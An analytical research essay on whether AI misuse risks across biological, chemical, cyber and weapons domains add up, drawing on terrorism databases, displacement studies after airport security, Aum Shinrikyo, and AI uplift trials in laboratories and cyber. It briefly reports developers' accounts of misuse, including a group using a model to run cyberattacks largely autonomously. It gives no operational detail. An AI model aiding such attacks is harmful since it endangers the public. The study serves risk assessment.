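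Some plotters move between unconventional weapons and bombs, which fall in the engineering domain. Binder counts 32 plots that the plotters themselves abandoned, at least 12 of which led to a conventional plot. In 2017 a cell in Sydney, directed by the Islamic State in Syria, gave up a planned chemical attack, tried and failed to put a bomb on an aircraft, and then went back to chemicals before the authorities stopped it. A British couple went from planning a ricin attack to planning a bombing. The true number is probably higher than 12, because investigators don't always learn what happened next. But people who have already started plotting are the most committed potential attackers, and they may switch weapons more readily than the rest.

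Insurgents look more like specialists. At least 43 per cent of the 284 attacks took place during active insurgencies, in countries such as Iraq, Sri Lanka and Syria. Al-Qaeda in Iraq was behind a surge in 2007, and its successor, the Islamic State, was behind another from 2014 to 2017. Large insurgent groups have repeatedly turned to chemical weapons over the past forty years, but Binder finds very little sign of serious biological, radiological or nuclear work among them. He attributes this to their limited technical resources and perhaps to doubts about whether such weapons would be worth the effort. If limited resources are the reason, insurgents would stop specialising once the other weapons became easier to develop.

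### Aum Shinrikyo

The standard example of one group working in two domains is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic sect. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo underground, killing thirteen people and injuring more than 5,500 (Zanders, *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*). The sect also had a biological weapons programme, which failed. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) reconstructs both programmes, partly from interviews with members, some of them on death row. Most earlier accounts had concentrated on the sect's oddities or its successful chemical attacks and paid far less attention to the biological programme, according to NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*.

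Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, attributed the difference to the kind of skill each domain needs. At the launch of the study, he said that growing bacteria takes a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). Researchers have drawn opposite lessons from the case. *CBRN Annotated Bib*, a survey of the literature on these weapons, notes that even people who discount the danger of such attacks cite Aum, because the group had so much difficulty.

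Aum is evidence both for and against adding the risks across domains. It was a single attacker working in two domains, so if somebody in 1993 had estimated the risk from a biology-only model and the risk from a chemistry-only model, both estimates would have included Aum. But Aum had enough money and people to work on both, and its failure in biology didn't stop it from making an attempt in chemistry. A group that can make an attempt in every domain should be counted in each domain's risk.

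Adding the risks would still overstate the total if Aum would have moved its chemists' budget into biology once biology started to work. We can't tell whether it would have, because its biology never worked. Aum also shows that a group can be flexible even if its members are specialists. Seiichi Endo was its leading biological expert, and Masami Tsuchiya, an organic chemist, worked on the nerve agents. They shared a purpose and a source of money. An AI model that could stand in for a missing specialist might let a much smaller and poorer group pursue both kinds of weapon, as Aum did.

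### Thieves, hacktivists and spies

People who attack computers mostly want money or information. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattack, each with its own estimates of the number of attackers, attempts per attacker, chance of success and damage. The models rate attackers on a scale of operational capacity from OC1, amateurs, to OC5, the top-priority operations of highly capable institutions. In one scenario an OC3 group runs ransomware, and in another an OC4 group disrupts infrastructure. The scale ranks attackers by what they can do, so it doesn't show whether an OC3 ransomware group would also try to poison people. The models measure harm as economic damage, which suits extortion and theft but is a poor fit for attackers who want to kill people.

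Even within cyber, the number of attackers is hard to estimate. When Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts how AI would change one scenario, the answers varied far more for quantities, such as the number of attackers, than for the chances of success. Some of that is inevitable, since probabilities, unlike head counts, can't exceed one. Still, the number of attackers matters a great deal for the overlap between domains, and it is among the least certain inputs.

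AI developers can observe some of these people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) described an extortion campaign, a fraudulent employment scheme from North Korea, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. The full report adds a romance-scam bot, a shop for stolen payment cards and a service for creating false identities. Nearly all of these schemes were meant to make money. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by GTG-1002, a suspected state-sponsored group that used the company's Claude model to carry out attacks largely autonomously.

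Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is more useful for comparing domains, because it covers biology and conventional weapons as well as cyber operations. The cyber cases involved suspected state spies, criminals after money and politically motivated individuals. One Russian espionage operation targeted more than twenty organisations, and one French-speaking hacktivist went after 42 targets connected with European politics and broke into at least 14. Three of the six weapons cases were in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. The projects included a guided rocket, a drone swarm and software for suppressing air defences. The five biological cases involved working scientists, several of them on state-supported programmes, and Anthropic doesn't claim that these scientists intended harm.

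These people mostly asked for help with work they already did. Anthropic says the weapons developers used Claude on hardware they already had and understood. Two members of a Chinese-speaking hacking group were undergraduates in computing, and one member was interviewing for a job in offensive security. Some of the biologists were writing grant applications. This fits the view that training ties attackers to one domain, in which case the risks simply add.

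None of the cyber, biological or weapons cases shows one user seeking help in all three fields. The closest is the Russian espionage operation, whose members stole a drone maker's software and spent several days reverse-engineering it to learn how the drone's vision system worked. They used a cyberattack to get engineering knowledge, but this looks more like a spy agency carrying out an assigned task than a would-be mass murderer choosing between methods.

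The absence of such a user is weaker evidence than it seems, because Anthropic chose these cases for being notable and reports them under separate headings. In another study, Anthropic analysed 832 accounts that it had banned between March 2025 and March 2026, but it included only accounts that had broken its rules on cyber misuse. The amateurs in START's records seem much like someone who would ask one clumsy question each about poisons, explosives and malware. Such a person would probably get three refusals and never appear in a case study.

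An account doesn't always correspond to one person. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the small team behind the drone swarm, and found one account in the biological cases that served more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller. Someone who used a different account for each domain would therefore look like several specialists, and a reseller's account could look like one person working across domains.

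States are the clearest case of the same attacker in several domains. Russia and China both appear in Anthropic's cyber and weapons cases. The Soviet Union, a nuclear power, also employed thousands of researchers in Biopreparat, its secret biological weapons programme. But a state can give each domain its own agency and budget and run them all at once, so there is little reason to reduce the summed risk for states unless two programmes compete for the same money or serve the same purpose. The reduction for shared attackers applies mainly to individuals and small groups, for whom there is the least evidence.

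### How many people are there?

After the Tokyo attack, several senior public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with one of these weapons within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). There has been much less of this terrorism since then than they feared. The number of ideologically motivated events in START's database has generally fallen since about 2000, and 2017 was the last year with more than ten.

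Catastrophic attacks are rare either because very few people want to carry them out or because plenty of people want to and can't. The essay *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* argues that bioterrorism has been rare mostly because of technological limits, and that large numbers of people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. If that's right, the number of attempts could rise steeply as attacks become easier. If willing people are scarce, the same few attempts would be spread across the four domains, and adding the domains' risks together could badly overstate the total.

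Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk of one narrow scenario, in which a person acting more or less alone engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. He starts with about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million with science or engineering degrees, and 200 million others. For each group, he estimates how many could make a virus, how many the authorities would stop, and how many would try in a given year. Without AI, he estimates that about 0.3 per million of the biologists and 0.01 per million of the largest group would try each year. The result is a 0.15 per cent chance of an epidemic each year, with a 90 per cent range from 0.02 to 1.4 per cent.

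Righetti assumes that about one attack in five would take off, so his result implies a serious attempt roughly once every 130 years. His rates are not far from Bostrom's guess that the apocalyptic residual is more than one person in a million, since a yearly rate of 0.01 per million comes to one person in two million over fifty years of adult life. The agreement doesn't prove much, because both figures are judgements about people who have hardly ever acted. Six experts and five forecasters with strong track records reviewed Righetti's estimates and gave similar medians, but their ranges were also very wide.

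The number of willing people may matter less than how much each of them can do. In *Who Should We Fear More*, Sandberg and Nelson (2020) asked whether biological risk comes mainly from the many people with few resources or the few with great resources. They model an attack as a chain of independent steps, and an actor's chance of passing each step rises with their power along an S-shaped curve. Power follows a power law, so most actors have very little and a few have an enormous amount. In the model, the likely perpetrator of a biological attack is a powerful actor, despite such actors being rare. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors quickly overtake powerful ones as the likely perpetrators.

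Adding steps to a plan reduces weak actors' expected successes faster than a powerful actor's. Suppose a thousand weak actors each have a 10 per cent chance of passing any step, and one powerful actor has a 90 per cent chance. If a plan has two steps, the expected number of successes is 10 for the weak actors combined and 0.81 for the powerful one. With three steps the figures are 1 and 0.73, and with five they are 0.01 and 0.59.

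Sandberg and Nelson wrote only about biology, but their model implies that different domains would draw on different successful attackers even if everyone had the same motives. A phishing campaign takes fewer difficult steps than an epidemic, so ordinary criminals are the most likely to succeed at phishing, while states or rich groups are the most likely to succeed at starting an epidemic. This difference would shrink if AI removed steps from the longer plans, because the same weak actors could then succeed in every domain. Nelson has since argued, with the former Pentagon official Rebecca Hersman, that AI companies focus too much on the lone virus-maker. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes them as saying that this leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

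The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a blog post about Bostrom's paper, he lists the usual examples, from guns and germs to computer hacking, and says he has yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more damage with any of them than they used to. He cites the technology writer Kevin Kelly's remark that one person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Sandberg, who had looked at an index of weapons' lethality. The index rises faster than exponentially up to the hydrogen bomb, but a Kalashnikov and a nuclear weapon are about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

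START's figures mostly support Hanson, since they show neither a rising number of events nor lone attackers who kill thousands. Binder does report that insurgents' chemical weapons have become more sophisticated over the past forty years, but insurgent armies aren't small groups in Hanson's sense. His objection is a good reason to distrust any claim that the danger has been growing steadily. It is weaker evidence about what happens if expert help suddenly becomes easy to get, because in every year of those data an attacker without expertise had to find an expert or become one. It also bears more on the size of each domain's risk than on how the risks combine. If small groups can't do much harm in any domain, the total is small whether or not it equals the sum of the separate risks.

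### People who never tried

However large the pool of attackers is, the calculation depends on what each one would have done if their preferred domain had been unavailable. Records of attacks and plots show only what people chose when every option was difficult.

With four equal domains, the total is the sum multiplied by (1 − 0.75s), where s is the flexible share of each domain's risk. If the record were representative, s might be 22 per cent, the minimum share of START's individuals with more than one type of weapon, and the total would be about 83 per cent of the sum. Or s might be 37.5 per cent, the share of abandoned plots known to have become conventional ones, and the total would be about 72 per cent. Neither figure is a good estimate of s. Someone who would have switched but never needed to looks like a specialist in these data, so the true share could be much higher. It could also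 be lower, because the 22 per cent includes people counted because of their group, and the 37.5 per cent comes from people who had already given up on one method. Neither figure covers cyber, where most attackers seem to want something other than deaths.

The largest gap in the data is people who considered an attack and did nothing. No database includes them, and they are the people a capable assistant is most likely to turn into attackers. Binder suggests that a significant number of the people behind successful conventional attacks may have looked into one of these weapons first and dropped the idea, but nobody has shown this. He thinks interviews with current and former prisoners could improve START's records considerably, but they were beyond the project's scope and would raise ethical problems. They would also reach only people who had pursued such a weapon and been caught, so they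 would miss those who only considered it.

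## Do attackers switch when another method becomes easier or harder?

We can learn more about whether attackers switch from cases where one method suddenly became harder while others did not than from records of plots. If attackers are flexible, other kinds of attack should then become more common. If most attackers stick to one method, attacks using the harder method should disappear without being replaced.

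### Airports and embassies

The United States began installing metal detectors in airports in early 1973, and other major airports worldwide had them by about the end of that year. *An Economic Study of US Aircraft Hijacking* showed that hijackings fell substantially afterward, and Landes, who wrote it, thought the pattern fitted deterrence. The authorities caught every hijacker from 1973 to 1976, and sentences between 1972 and 1974 averaged almost 30 years.

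*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examines how policies against one kind of attack affected other kinds. It uses quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 on transnational terrorism, meaning incidents that involve people or institutions of more than one country. Its method, vector autoregression, predicts the number of attacks of each type in a quarter from recent numbers of all types, so it can detect a rise in kidnappings that follows a fall in hijackings. Added variables that switch on at the date of a new policy measure how far each type shifted afterwards. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and diplomatic incidents fell, while assassinations, kidnappings and barricade missions (in which attackers seize a building and hold hostages) rose. Fortifying American embassies reduced barricade missions in the long run but increased assassinations.

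Lum, Kennedy and Sherley later pooled five studies of airport security and estimated about 6.25 fewer hijackings per period and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds, according to CrimeSolutions' *Metal Detectors and Security Screenings*, a US Department of Justice summary. The combined change was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Bocchino, in *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, reports that Enders also found a one-for-one switch from hijackings to kidnappings and hostage-taking. If all attackers behaved like this, the flexible share of the risk would be close to 100 per cent, and the total for four equal domains would be about a quarter of the sum.

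The same number of attacks can do more harm. In *Patterns of Transnational Terrorism, 1970-99* (Enders and Sandler, 2001), airport metal detectors are associated with 5.62 more fatal incidents a quarter. The long-run figure is 9.46, because a rise in one quarter partly carries over into the next. The US National Science Foundation reports that Sandler reached a similar conclusion about embassies, where attackers who bypassed the buildings and targeted people may have caused fewer incidents but more human harm. His estimates with Enders don't fully support this. In them, the 1985 embassy security programme is associated with 5.92 fewer fatal incidents a quarter, and the 1976 programme has no detectable effect.

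The figures for fatal incidents are fragile, as Enders and Sandler acknowledge. When they added data up to the end of 1999, the effect of the detectors shrank to about 4.5 incidents a quarter and was barely statistically significant. A variable that switches on in 1973 also captures any other lasting change from around that time, and their series begins in 1970, which leaves only twelve quarters before the detectors for comparison. A model with no policy variables fitted the data better. The five pooled studies provide little independent confirmation, since four of them used data from between 1968 and 1988 and so covered many of the same attacks.

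That better-fitting model does support one assumption behind the shared pool, that attackers have limited resources. It has two states, one with many fatal incidents and one with few. In the busy state, attacks hover around 21.5 a quarter, and any spike above that level disappears by the next quarter. Enders and Sandler had expected this, because groups in a busy period have already stretched their money and people. Groups in that position have to choose between methods.

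Other researchers have found much less switching. Hsu's *Unstoppable?* (2011) studied three counterterrorism measures using the Global Terrorism Database and in most cases found no displacement, the criminologists' word for offenders moving to another target, place or method. Hsu and Apel's *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion* (2015) re-examined the effect of metal detectors but followed only groups that had attacked aviation before. This is a better test than a worldwide count because these groups had a method to switch from. Some other kinds of attack rose and others fell.

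In *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018) found no support for the idea that tighter security inside the United States after September 2001 pushed attacks onto American targets abroad. Perry's study of Israel's West Bank Barrier found fewer suicide bombings and deaths, with little if any apparent displacement, although in some places attackers turned to opportunistic attacks that needed less planning.

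Neither finding rules out a change in how deadly the remaining attacks were. *A Deadlier Post-9/11 Terrorism Landscape for the USA Abroad* (Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall, 2020) reports that the share of attacks that killed somebody rose from 23 per cent before October 2001 to about 64 per cent afterwards. Excluding Iraq and Afghanistan, the rise was 18 percentage points.

Part of the disagreement may come from mixing different kinds of attacker. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a rational choice model*, found that fewer hijackers tried to divert airliners to Cuba after Cuba made hijacking a crime. Someone who wanted to get to Cuba had no reason to try kidnapping instead, so the law probably stopped him altogether. A group that wanted hostages to bargain with had several ways to take them, so it could switch methods.

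The airport studies are the closest of these cases to planned mass killing, since many of the attackers belonged to organised groups with a cause. But these attackers switched to methods close to what they could already do. A group that can hijack an aircraft already has the weapons and nerve to kidnap someone, whereas a group that builds bombs lacks most of the skills needed to grow a pathogen. The studies therefore suggest that political groups are willing to switch methods, but do not show that they could move between domains. A general assistant would reduce the skill needed to move, so the share of attackers able to switch domains could grow as models improve, even if motives did not change.

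Detectors also made a method harder, while an AI model makes methods easier. A group whose hijackings have stopped working must switch methods or give up, but a group whose bombs still work can ignore a new option. Dugan and colleagues found that hijackings increased after several attempts close together, but only if those attempts had succeeded. This suggests that attackers are drawn to methods they have seen work. If so, a domain that an assistant had made easier might go unused for years and then, after one success, attract attackers from all the other domains.

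### Ordinary crime and British gas

Criminologists have studied displacement mostly in ordinary crime, by looking at what happens after measures such as better locks or extra policing. Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed more than 200 evaluations of such measures, of which 102 allowed some check on displacement. Those 102 evaluations contained 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of the observations, and in 27 per cent crime also fell among targets or places that the measure didn't cover, which criminologists call diffusion of benefits.

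The first figure is a share of observations, not of criminals who switch, and an observation counts the same whether one burglar moved or all of them did. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *About the Data Presented in Table 1* explains that two reviewers recorded whether each observation was "consistent with" displacement, and recommends treating the results as a general guide.

Reviews of policing support the same conclusion. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) concluded that when police concentrate on small areas, displacement of crime is far from inevitable, and the benefits are more likely to spread to nearby areas. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits*, a review of 43 studies covering larger areas, found no significant overall evidence of either effect.

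These results apply poorly to mass killing. Most ordinary offenders want a modest gain and lose little by giving up, while someone who has decided to kill hundreds of people has a stronger reason to look for another way. Many of the studies also measured whether crime moved to nearby streets. However, if crime falls outside the targeted area because offenders don't know where the extra policing stops, a plotter whom an AI model refuses to help with chemistry might assume that it would also refuse to help with biology, and never ask.

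The best-known evidence on people with a very strong motive comes from suicide. During the 1960s and 1970s, Britain replaced its poisonous domestic gas with gas that contained little carbon monoxide. Suicides by gas in England and Wales fell almost to zero, and the overall suicide rate fell by about 30 per cent, so other methods did not fully replace gas. Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that gas suicides declined in every age group and both sexes as carbon monoxide levels fell. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, related the episode to crime prevention because it seemed to show that removing an opportunity can prevent an act altogether.

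The evidence is less clear in Scotland and the Netherlands, where the change of gas seemed to have a smaller effect on suicides. Clarke and Mayhew argued in *Crime as Opportunity* (1989) that suicides by other methods happened to rise there at the same time, which hid the benefit. They may be right, but people switching from gas to other methods would also have caused that rise.

A mass killing takes planning, which gives the plotter time to find an alternative, while domestic gas was already in people's homes and needed no preparation. So the British case probably overstates how many would-be mass killers would give up. It is more informative about the number of attempts. Many people died who would have lived if gas had not been within reach, so easy access increased the number of acts as well as changing the method.

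Low displacement means that a general assistant's total risk is close to the sum of its risks in each domain, because each newly easy domain would bring in its own attackers. The airport studies, at least as Enders and Sandler interpret them, support a total well below that sum.

### Defending against someone who chooses

Flexible attackers also change how much a defender gains by closing one route. *Nature plays with dice* (Golany, Kaplan and colleagues, 2009) compared two ways of dividing a limited budget among sites that need protection. The defender should concentrate on the sites where each unit of money does the most good if chance decides where harm strikes, but should spread the money to reduce the damage possible at the most vulnerable sites if an adversary chooses the site.

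In an invented example, ten attackers each make one attempt a year. Before any spending on defence, an attempt kills an average of 100 people in domain A, 80 in B and 20 in C. The defender has 60 units of money, and each unit spent on a domain lowers the average there by one death per attempt. In the first row of the table, six attackers always use A, three always use B and one always uses C. In the second row, all ten see the defences and choose whichever domain is still the deadliest.

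| Expected deaths a year | No defence | All 60 units on A | 40 units on A, 20 on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers with fixed methods | 860 | 500 | 560 |
| Attackers who choose | 1,000 | 800 | 600 |

Concentrating spending on A is best if attackers' methods are fixed, but most of that money is wasted if attackers can choose their method. The first 20 units bring A down to the level of B, and attackers then switch to B. After that, only spending on both domains together reduces the toll further.

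The error is larger if the defender can close a domain completely. A defender who assumes attackers have fixed methods expects to save 600 lives a year by closing A and another 240 by closing B. If attackers can choose, closing A saves only 200, because all ten move to B, and then closing B saves 600. The defender therefore expects three times the actual benefit from the first closure and less than half the actual benefit from the second. The developer of a general assistant overestimates the benefit of a closure in the same way if it blocks help with chemistry, leaves help with biology available, and assumes total risk has fallen by the whole chemical risk.

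Attackers can adapt to defences because they usually move second. *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* points out that a state generally commits at least some of its defences before a terrorist decides where to strike. An AI developer also moves first, since a user can find out what a released model refuses to do before choosing a plan.

Powell (2007), in *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources*, starts with sites where money spent protecting one has no effect on the others. He then adds border defence, intelligence and counterterrorist operations, which protect every site if they succeed. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (2023) similarly distinguishes defensive measures, which make attacks more costly or less likely to succeed, from proactive ones, such as capturing or killing terrorists. Enders favours proactive measures. He told Bocchino that freezing terrorists'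 assets and reducing their numbers thwart every form of attack, whereas protecting against one form encourages terrorists to use another.

Powell also considers threats that are only partly strategic, such as the combined danger to public health from bioterrorism and natural outbreaks. Better disease surveillance would keep much of its value even if every bioterrorist switched to explosives, because natural outbreaks such as influenza would continue. Defences against chemical weapons or computer network intrusions protect against fewer natural hazards, so more of their value depends on how attackers would respond.

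All of these models assume that attackers pursue a goal with some competence. The essay *Terrorism Is Not About Terror* disputes this, arguing that terrorist groups are mostly ineffective and sabotage themselves because their members really want status and belonging. Such people might keep using their group's traditional weapon long after a better one became available. But even a minority of flexible attackers can change the defender's best plan. In the example above, which uses invented numbers, splitting the money between A and B becomes the better choice once about 23 per cent of the attackers choose freely.

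### Attackers who would otherwise use guns, bombs or vehicles

People who now use ordinary weapons are probably the largest group that might switch to a newly easy domain. Bocchino reports that Enders and Sandler found that more than half of all transnational terrorist events involved bombs. They also found that terrorists had moved from small bombs and incendiary devices to larger, deadlier ones, so attackers have switched to a more destructive method in at least one case.

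Suppose a hundred people a year attack with guns, vehicles or simple bombs and kill five people each on average, for a total of 500 deaths. An AI model then makes another method easy enough that an attempt with it kills 50 on average, and ten of the hundred switch. The expected toll rises to 950. A count of attacks would miss this increase, because it comes entirely from the higher average harm per attempt.

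Attackers who have already considered both conventional and unconventional weapons seem the most likely to switch. START's records include plotters who dropped an unconventional weapon for a conventional one. If they did so because the unconventional weapon was too difficult, a capable assistant could help people like them continue with it. Perry's findings are a reason for caution, though, because the attackers who adapted to the West Bank Barrier chose simpler attacks. Many people may prefer a knife or a car that will work to a more ambitious plan that may not.

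Ordinary weapons also give attackers a baseline above zero, which removes some of the double counting. The amount removed depends on how much the new methods improve on those weapons. Take a flexible attacker who would kill five people on average with a gun. If AI help would let him kill eight in one domain, seven in a second or six in a third, the separate gains are 3, 2 and 1. These sum to 6, but he makes only one attempt, so the total gain is 3, or half the sum. If the AI-assisted figures were 80, 70 and 60, the separate gains would sum to 195 and the total gain would be 75, about 38 per cent of the sum. Without the gun, the proportion would be about 38 per cent in both cases. An ordinary alternative therefore removes much of the double counting only when the new methods are barely better than the old one, and in that case they add the least harm.

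Some new attackers may be people who are not violent now. Enders and Sandler use a model in which a group divides its resources between attacks, which may fail, and legal activities such as propaganda, which bring a guaranteed gain. If a new technology made attacks more likely to succeed, then depending on its attitude to risk, a group might move money and people from legal activities to attacks and attempt more of them. This wouldn't by itself make the general assistant's total risk equal the sum of the risks from the four single-domain models, because any one of those models might have led the same propagandists to violence.

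## Do the domains share the same bottlenecks, and does a general assistant relieve them?

A shared bottleneck is an obstacle that would stop the same person in every domain. Switching from bombs to chemicals, or from chemicals to germs, gains him little because he meets the same obstacle again. But if an AI model helps him past it, he becomes more dangerous in all four domains at once.

The table's entries for the six obstacles are broad judgements, because nobody seems to have measured the obstacles in all four domains on one scale.

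| Obstacle | Biological | Chemical | Cyber | Engineering | How far shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Extensive, and hard for an outsider to apply | Extensive, but a trained chemist can work from written instructions | Specialist, though software can now apply much of it | Slight for a crude bomb, vast for a nuclear weapon | Everywhere, but different knowledge each time |
| Materials and equipment | A laboratory and controlled supplies | Regulated chemicals in quantity | A computer | Everyday parts for a drone, fissile material for a nuclear weapon | The three physical domains |
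| Practical skill | High, and learned by practice | Considerable, with danger to the maker | Little, if software does the work | Building and testing by hand | The three physical domains |
| Organisation | Money and months of steady work | The same, growing with the quantity | One person for a small attack, a team for a large one | One person for a simple device, a state for a nuclear weapon | Everywhere, and more so for larger attacks |
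| Secrecy | Purchases and laboratory work may attract notice | Purchases and accidents may attract notice | Intrusions leave digital traces | Purchases and tests may attract notice | Everywhere |
| Delivery | Spreading the agent, unless it is contagious | Exposing many people before the agent disperses | Predicting what an intrusion will do | Getting the device to its target | Everywhere, but a different problem each time |

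Secrecy is the most widely shared of these obstacles. Anyone preparing an attack has to avoid attention, and the habits that help a poisoner do so would mostly help a bomb-maker too. Delivery is also an obstacle in every domain, but knowing how to get a device past a guard does not help someone spread a disease.

Without an assistant, knowledge is a separate obstacle in each domain, because studying chemistry doesn't teach someone virology. A general assistant can explain both subjects, which makes knowledge close to a single obstacle. However, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, acknowledges in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that help with information may not get an attacker past practical requirements such as a laboratory and dangerous materials.

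### What a shared bottleneck does to the sum

Suppose an attacker has a 5 per cent chance of getting past the shared obstacles, such as staying funded and undetected, and then a 20 per cent chance of managing the part specific to his domain. His overall chance is 1 per cent, whichever of the four domains he chooses. The next table gives his chance with three kinds of help from an AI model, and the gains in percentage points.

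| What the help improves | Chance in any one domain | Gain in one domain | Sum of the four gains | Gain of one flexible attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The domain-specific part, from 20% to 80% | 4% | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| The shared part, from 5% to 50% | 10% | 9 | 36 | 9 |
| Both | 40% | 39 | 156 | 39 |

The shared obstacles determine how large the risks are, but whether the risks add depends on the attackers' flexibility. If the model leaves these obstacles in place, they cap the gain in every domain. Even perfect help with biology could not raise the attacker's chance of success above 5 per cent, so each domain's risk is small and so is their sum. If the model removes the obstacles, all four risks rise together. In either case, a flexible attacker makes only one attempt, so the total is a quarter of the sum in every row. If each attacker were tied to one domain, the total would equal the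 sum.

Groups that have the resources to attempt every domain are an exception. Aum Shinrikyo tried two. Suppose such a group makes one attempt in each of the four domains with the help described in the first row, and that the shared obstacles either stop all four attempts, as when the police break up the group, or stop none of them. Its expected number of successes is 0.16, the sum of four 4 per cent chances. But its chance of at least one success is only about 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if the attempts were independent. So a shared bottleneck can make the chance of a catastrophe much lower than the sum of the separate chances, even when expected harm is exactly additive.

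### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on whether AI relieves the practical obstacles in biology is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory with no human guidance. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous biological requests.

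The preregistered main measure was completion of the three core tasks, which four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without (6.6 per cent) achieved. The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8 per cent succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. An analysis of all the tasks together, which the researchers devised after seeing the results, estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95 per cent interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with anything from a modest hindrance to a large benefit.

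The interval is wide because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed had expected 12 and 27 per cent. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing. Hong and colleagues also broke the four tasks that followed basic pipetting into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate than the internet group on 21 of them. That suggests AI helped people start and get further, even if it did not help them finish.

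Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model. Handling cells without contaminating them may be easier to learn by watching than by reading. In the cloning task, the models often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended the wrong supplies, and novices may not have known enough to notice. These results fit *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which describes the main barrier for an untrained person as often skill rather than knowledge.

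The trial tested only some of the obstacles. Participants didn't have to find a laboratory, buy materials or hide what they were doing, and they were paid for their time. Even if AI did make success 1.4 times as likely at a typical task, we still wouldn't know whether it helps with money or secrecy, the obstacles most likely to be shared across domains. The tasks were also separate, so nobody had to carry one project through to the end. But the models tested are more than a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst case for current models.

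### Other results in biology and chemistry

AI assistance has shown a much larger effect in tests on paper than Hong and colleagues found when people had to do the work by hand. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in December 2025, reports that non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people using the internet alone. The interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, well above the value of 1 that would mean no effect. Because this is a ratio of odds rather than probabilities, a 10 per cent success rate in the internet group would correspond to about 34 per cent in the AI group.

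UK AISI also says that novices in its own studies succeeded at hard laboratory tasks with an AI model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates for these studies, and the heavier users may simply have been more persistent. In Hong and colleagues' trial, heavier use of the models did not predict success at growing cells.

AI developers have reached mixed conclusions in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. In July 2026, Anthropic said it was treating Claude Opus 5 as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical or biological weapons, but not novel ones. A month earlier, it had judged that its weaker Claude Sonnet 5 gave only limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons, though it was uncertain about this. *CB Threat Models*, notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview,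 describes a trial with biologists who had doctorate-level training but no weapons expertise. Expert graders judged that none of their plans was both greatly improved by the model and credible to carry out.

The thresholds behind these judgements also leave out some of the shared bottlenecks. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Anthropic's threshold as of May 2025 was based on what people with a basic scientific background could achieve with a model, assuming they had funding and up to a year to spend. This assumption is a sensible way to isolate the effect of expertise, but it means a model could cross the threshold without relieving a shortage of money or time, two of the obstacles most likely to stop an attacker in every domain.

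There is less evidence on chemistry than on biology. If Danzig was right about the skills the two fields need, written advice should help more in chemistry. UK AISI compared models with doctorate-level experts on separate sets of open-ended questions in biology and chemistry. Models first beat the biologists in early 2024 and by 2025 scored about 60 per cent higher than them, and their chemistry scores were catching up fast. But the developers' published tests concentrate on biology. The table of contents of a system card that Anthropic published in February 2026 lists a series of separate biological trials and tests, but has only one entry for chemical risks.

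### Software that does the work itself

Cyber looked much like biology until recently. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial run at RAND, an American research organisation, for the UK AI Security Institute. In the trial, 157 people tried to complete three simulated attacks from start to finish, with or without several of the same 2025 models. AI made no statistically significant difference in most comparisons, and almost nobody finished the harder attacks with or without it. On the easiest attack, AI made novices 18 percentage points more likely to finish and technically trained people 5 points more likely. AI helped most in the early stages, as it seems to have done in the biology trial.

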